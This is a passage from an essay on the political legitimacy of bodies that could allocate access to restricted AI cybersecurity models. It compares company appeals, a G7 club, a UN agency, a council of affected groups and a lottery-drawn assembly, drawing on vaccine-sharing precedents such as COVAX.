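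Openness of this kind must let critics dispute officials' targets, as well as check whether they were met. Critics must also be able to dispute the choice of people to whom officials answer, because an institution can be highly accountable to only some of those it affects, as the World Bank has long been to its biggest donors. Someone who thinks Anthropic should rank applicants by need instead of reach, for example, has to know the company's reasons as well as its data. Buchanan and Keohane expect journalists, researchers and campaign groups to do much of this checking and criticism. They also treat the continuing consent of democratic states as normally necessary for legitimacy, though not sufficient.

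### Why they do not require a world democracy

Buchanan and Keohane argue, much as Christiano does, that the conditions for global democracy don't exist, although many people would expect a global institution to need a system in which everyone has an equal say. There is no worldwide public whose members regularly discuss common problems, and no agreement that a world government would be good. A federation of existing states would inherit the faults of its undemocratic members.

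They think their standard still serves some democratic values. When information is available everywhere, it is harder for an institution to ignore any group's interests, and people can respond to its reasons instead of merely submitting to its power.

A democrat can object that being able to criticise a body does not give people power over it. Suppose an access body publishes its criteria, invites comments from Malawi's hospitals, answers each one carefully and rejects them all. It could do this for twenty years and still meet the standard, provided that its reasons were decent and it violated nobody's basic rights. Malawians could criticise its decisions in an informed way, but they could not overrule or replace it. The same objection applies to the campaign groups that are supposed to speak for Malawians, such as a research institute in London, because Malawians do not elect them.

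The political scientists Erman and Furendal (2025) lend this objection some support in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They write that because AI affects everyone, its development and use should arguably be under democratic control. They add that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy.

The objection is right about what the Malawians would lack, but it doesn't show that they should obstruct the access body in the meantime, because the likely alternative is that a company or government would decide with fewer constraints. Buchanan and Keohane offer their standard only "for the time being". They discuss global democracy mainly as an equal say for everyone, and don't examine smaller measures, such as a lottery for seats, that might give outsiders some power without a world electorate.

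### Whether good results would be enough

Other people think that even this standard is too demanding. A patient in Lima wants the hospital's computers to work and may have no interest in helping to choose who searches them for flaws. The argument from results runs as follows:

1. Outsiders have a claim that deciders protect their interests.
2. A say in the decision is useful to them only as a means to that protection.
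3. Experts who represent nobody can protect them at least as well as a representative body.
4. Therefore, experts who get good results owe outsiders no say.

Suppose a panel of experts prevents 100 hospital shutdowns a year, and a slower, representative council would prevent 80. It would be hard to tell the patients affected by the other 20 shutdowns that they suffered for the sake of participation. Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit partly supports this thought, and it would be strange to prefer a participatory body however badly it performed.

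But suppose also that 90 of the panel's 100 prevented shutdowns are in rich countries and 10 are in poor ones, while the council's figures are 45 and 35. The panel prevents more shutdowns in total, but poor countries suffer 25 more under it than under the council. The third premise is therefore true only once somebody has chosen a measure of success. Experts can count shutdowns, but their expertise doesn't determine how much extra weight to give a hospital with no backup generator and no other hospital within 100 kilometres.

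The second premise is also doubtful, because Fung's argument from autonomy applies even when the deciders choose well. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, accept that outcomes are one important part of good AI governance, but warn that attention to them can hide whether the procedure was good.

In practice, nobody has shown that the results for outsiders are good, since Mosk had no data on who installed the Glasswing partners' patches.

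The argument from results works best where everyone agrees on what success would be. If two teams are testing the same repair, people abroad need only the better test. The argument also has some force in an emergency, until there is time to consult people. It can't settle whether the Malawian hospitals or the Kenyan payments should come first, because people disagree about what counts as a good result.

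### What the UN bodies may decide

At the beginning of December 2026, several UN bodies could discuss whether someone should give the Malawian network a restricted model, but none could provide one or order a company to do so.

The existing arrangement closest in subject is the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on the security of information technology. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a forum for "State-led discussions". States held its first substantive session in July. It has a yearly plenary and two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on building up countries' defences, which were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December. The groups cannot settle anything themselves, but rules set out in a 2025 United Nations report allow them to pass draft recommendations to the plenary. The plenary works by consensus, and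 EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that this gives any state a veto in practice.

The 2025 UN report records a proposal to make it easier for all states to obtain security products and tools, and another that developing countries should have ready access to tools for detecting and responding to attacks. States only "took note" of the first, and the second appears in a list of ideas with "varying levels of support". Neither proposal is a commitment or specifies who would have to provide the tools.

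At the July session, several governments warned that AI automates the discovery of vulnerabilities, according to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Some delegations also wanted to avoid duplicating other UN talks on AI, which have their own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Unless someone connects the two subjects, each forum could leave restricted security models to the other. Egriselda López of El Salvador is well placed to connect them because she chairs the Global Mechanism and co-chairs the Dialogue.

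The Global Mechanism allows too little of the outside criticism that Buchanan and Keohane rely on. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 92 non-governmental organisations applied to take part and that objections from states kept out 50 of them. Russia alone objected to 43. A single state can exclude an organisation without explaining why, and the organisation has no formal appeal. According to *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, Russian officials considered some of the applicants politicised, and European states rejected some Russian organisations in turn. States had agreed to the objection procedure by consensus, so nobody broke the rules. But they had also promised to engage outside groups in a "systematic, sustained, and substantive manner", and excluding more than half of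 the applicants without giving reasons is hard to reconcile with that promise.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, published a preliminary report on 1 July. CADE (2026), a project on civil society's part in digital governance, says the report should give governments a shared evidence base. The panel assesses the science and has no authority over what companies do.

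The Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that it drew delegations from 163 countries and produced a summary by its two chairs rather than binding decisions.

Government institutes that test AI models for dangers formed a network in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Kenya and the EU. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. In late 2025 they replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which describes its work fairly. An institute may persuade its own government to act, but the network can't decide who gets access to a company's models.

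These bodies could still influence an allocation. The panel could estimate how long hospitals in different countries take to install patches, and governments could use the estimates to agree on how much warning to recommend. The recommendation would have an effect only if whoever controls a model, or the release of a patch, followed it.

### Two schemes for sharing vaccines

Health officials have more experience allocating scarce protection across borders. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). It objected that companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might never be able to afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

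Under the framework, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine manufacturers that want the samples sign contracts with WHO and choose from a list of commitments. For example, a manufacturer can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or to reserve 10% for WHO at affordable prices. If doses weren't set aside during production, poor countries would get theirs only after manufacturers had filled rich countries' orders. Companies also contribute about $28 million a year to monitoring and preparation.

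COVAX had no such contracts to call on. WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020, after Covid-19 had begun to spread, to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together.

| Scheme | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Donations in the 2009 flu pandemic, before the framework | About 200 million doses | 78 million doses, to 77 countries |
| Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework | About a tenth of participating manufacturers' vaccine in a future pandemic, and about $28 million a year | Yearly payments; no flu pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promises |
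| COVAX | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | About 900 million by then, and nearly 2 billion by its close in December 2023 |

COVAX missed its own target by more than half, at the time when doses were most valuable. One reason was that rich countries made their own deals with manufacturers and took much of the early supply. Another was that COVAX had counted on one large producer, the Serum Institute of India, and the Indian government restricted exports when infections surged there in the spring of 2021. Still, according to modelling that Gavi has published, COVAX prevented about 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, it did badly on keeping its word and well on comparative benefit.

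An AI company could likewise commit itself by contract, before the next powerful model exists, to reserve a tenth of some service for organisations in poorer countries. But its government could stop it from keeping that commitment. India's export restrictions did to COVAX roughly what the US directive of June 2026 did to Anthropic's foreign users, so a reserve would be safer with suppliers in more than one country.

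The bargain behind the flu framework will be harder to copy. Indonesia had virus samples that vaccine manufacturers needed. Malawi's hospitals could offer reports of attacks on their systems, which would help defenders elsewhere, but Anthropic can build and sell its models without those reports.

Unlike an extra dose of vaccine, an extra copy of a patch costs almost nothing to supply, so no share of patches needs to be reserved for countries such as Malawi. Early warning and the labour of installing patches are scarce, so a reserve should consist of warnings and technicians' time. Vaccinating some people usually makes their neighbours a little safer, whereas publishing a patch can put people who haven't installed it in more danger. A scheme would therefore have to count patches installed, because if it counted patches released, as COVAX counted doses delivered, it could report complete success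 while hospitals became less safe.

Access to the model is different again, because a user can turn it against others. As an invented example, suppose each organisation with direct access has a 0.2% chance per year of letting the model fall into criminals' hands. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, with 100 organisations, and about 63% with 500. This is why a programme can't hand out models as freely as doses. In this respect a model like Mythos is more like the virus sample than the vaccine, because the sample goes only to laboratories that can contain it, while many more people receive the benefits.

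A company could apply the same division by reserving scans instead of seats. Anthropic's Enterprise customers already get scans by Mythos 5 without controlling the model directly. A tenth of that scanning capacity could go to software that hospitals in poorer countries depend on. The Malawian network would still need direct access to run attack tests on its oxygen system, but most organisations that want their software repaired would not.

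Someone would have to decide which software to scan first. COVAX began with a formula that gave each country vaccine doses for the same share of its population, up to 20 percent. Anyone could check the formula, but it ignored how badly the disease was hitting each country. A formula for scans that gave more weight to need would be fairer but easier to dispute, so it would matter who wrote it.

### The company, with an independent appeal

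In the first arrangement, the company still decides who gets access, but it publishes how it ranks applicants and lets an independent panel overturn its refusals. Applicants speak for themselves, but no one represents the people who depend on them.

The company is strongest on comparative benefit, since it knows the model best and can decide within days. Publication would also let outsiders check whether it follows its own rules. Buchanan and Keohane meant their standard for intergovernmental bodies, though Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and a democratic public. Applying it to a company stretches it further, because Anthropic claims no right to rule anyone, but their point about withheld information still holds.

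If the company ranked by reach, the Kenyan payment system would get the place, and an appeal wouldn't help the Malawian network, because the panel couldn't change the criteria. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar limit, since the company is bound by its rulings on individual posts but not by its recommendations about the rules. An appeal panel that could also send a criterion back for public comment would partly meet the objection.

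The panel still wouldn't make the company a democratic authority. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that technology companies may strengthen transparency and accountability but currently lack the right kind of authority to democratise AI governance. The panel also couldn't protect applicants from governments. If US officials barred foreigners again, winning an appeal wouldn't help the Malawians.

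### A club of allied governments

A group such as the G7 could decide jointly which defenders get access first. The G7 already has the AI companies' attention. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that leading AI executives joined the G7 leaders at their table in Évian, weeks before the UN's Dialogue met in Geneva.

A club of democratic states would have its members' consent, which most of the other arrangements would struggle to get. Its members could order companies to comply, they have practice in keeping secrets from attackers, and their parliaments could question ministers about who gets access. It is therefore a serious candidate on both integrity and benefit.

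But the seven countries contain only about a tenth of the world's people. The ministers might well pick a water company in Ohio over hospitals in Malawi or payments in Kenya. Buchanan and Keohane warned that because democratic states tend to be richer and more powerful than others, making an institution answer to them may work against the world's poorest people. If the ministers did help Malawi, that help would depend on their voters' goodwill, and Malawians could do nothing if voters withdrew it.

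The club could reserve some places for non-members and give public reasons for how it filled them. That would help, though the members would still decide how many places to reserve and could abolish them in a crisis.

### A body with a UN mandate

The UN General Assembly could set up an agency with technical staff and a board of governments. Malawi and Kenya would both have a claim to sit on the board or vote for its members, which no club of rich countries would offer them. The board would represent every government, but some peoples would still lack representation.

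The board's voting rule would be a problem if it followed the Global Mechanism and decided by consensus. If each of the 193 member states had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a decision, at least one would object 86% of the time, and the Malawian network could wait for years. Buchanan and Keohane think that legitimacy doesn't require the consent of every state, because requiring it would give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions.

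Majority voting would avoid the veto, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much voting power as India. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that, on Thomas Christiano's account of democracy, international law made by equal votes is illegitimate if the voters' stakes are unequal. Weighting votes by stakes would meet this objection, but only if the agency could measure the stakes.

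Because some governments on the board would also employ hackers, the technical staff would have to keep the details of unrepaired flaws from the board, and answer to someone who could check that they had. The agency would also need power over the companies. The General Assembly can't order a Californian company to do anything, so the US government would have to require or at least permit the company to cooperate, and a future government could reverse that decision.

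### A council of affected groups

*Global Stakeholder Democracy* (Macdonald, 2008) proposes organising representation around public power rather than territory. Public power is power that shapes people's lives in ways that call for democratic control, whether or not a state holds it. The people over whom an organisation has such power form a stakeholder community, which can authorise its representatives and hold them to account by means other than elections.

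Hospitals, water suppliers, banks and the volunteers who maintain free software might each have seats on the body that decides access. A federation of hospital associations could appoint a delegate for two years, publish the delegate's votes and recall anyone who ignored its instructions. Hospitals in Malawi and Peru would share a delegate who understood how slowly hospitals patch their software, whereas their foreign ministers might have other priorities.

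Global bodies can allocate real resources while giving the people affected a vote. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has 20 voting seats on its board, half for donors and half for those who receive or carry out its programmes. The second half includes a seat for communities affected by the diseases. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes in each half, so the donors can't outvote the rest. A council on access to AI cyber capabilities could similarly require separate majorities from model suppliers and from the sectors at risk.

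Someone still has to choose the groups, and so decide who counts as affected. If hospitals have one seat and banks have three, the Kenyan payment system will probably win. Organised groups also have an advantage. Hospital directors have associations, but patients who travel a day to reach a clinic often have none, and the directors may not share the patients' priorities. EU Cyber Direct expects well-resourced organisations in Europe and North America to supply most of the outside expertise in the UN's thematic groups unless somebody intervenes. A council would need to pay for delegates, interpreters and staff from poorer countries, or it would have the same imbalance.

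By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, such a council would be good at disputing its own terms, because its members would have opposing interests and inside knowledge. Its comparative benefit is less certain, because delegates who bargain over every application could take longer to decide than attackers need to find the flaw.

### A world assembly drawn by lot

The last arrangement is a global assembly that relies on neither elections nor interest groups. Organisers draw several hundred or a thousand people at random from the world's population, pay them to attend, and let them question experts and opposing advocates for several weeks. The assembly sets priorities for the next two years, such as whether hospitals come before payment systems and how much warning hospitals should get before a patch appears. A technical body then applies those priorities to individual applications.

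Because the members work in advance, they need no secret information, and nobody has to wait for them in an emergency. If they had ranked hospitals first, the Malawian network would get the last available place without a new debate, and the Kenyan applicants could read the reasons.

A lottery represents kinds of people better than it represents countries. In a draw of 100 people, the chance that anyone comes from Malawi is only about one in four, but people who depend on slow, underfunded clinics would almost certainly be included. If 60% of the world's population would rank hospitals first after hearing the arguments, an assembly of 100 would have a majority for hospitals about 97% of the time. This assumes that those drawn agree to take part and that the organisers don't steer them.

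One danger is that whoever writes the assembly's questions and picks its experts can steer its answers. The bigger objection is that nobody elected its members. A Kenyan who disagrees with the outcome can't vote them out, and has no obvious reason to defer to a thousand strangers just because they resemble the world's population. Publishing the evidence and letting a newly drawn assembly revise the priorities would help critics challenge the decisions, though it wouldn't give them control.

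The 2021 Global Assembly is a small precedent. Its 100 members, chosen by lottery, discussed the climate crisis and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but governments were free to ignore it. An assembly on access to AI cyber capabilities would have the same weakness unless the company or its government promised beforehand to follow the assembly's priorities or publicly explain any departure from them.

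### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who has representatives | Who can contest | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with an appeal | The company; a panel can overturn refusals | Nobody; applicants speak for themselves | Rejected applicants, but not over the criteria unless the company allows it | The company writes the rules, and its government can override them |
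| Club of allied governments | Ministers of the member states | Citizens of the member states | Members' parliaments, courts and press | Outsiders depend on the members' goodwill |
| Body with a UN mandate | A board of states, with technical staff | Every state, including undemocratic ones | Governments, and any outside groups they admit | Vetoes, and no power over companies without their governments' help |
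| Council of affected groups | Delegates of sectors and communities | Groups with an organisation and a seat | Member groups, which can recall delegates, and groups that claim a seat | Unorganised people drop out, and someone must choose the groups |
| World assembly drawn by lot | Randomly chosen people set priorities; a technical body applies them | A cross-section of the world's population | Critics, who can put their case to the next assembly | Nobody authorised the members, and those with power may ignore them |
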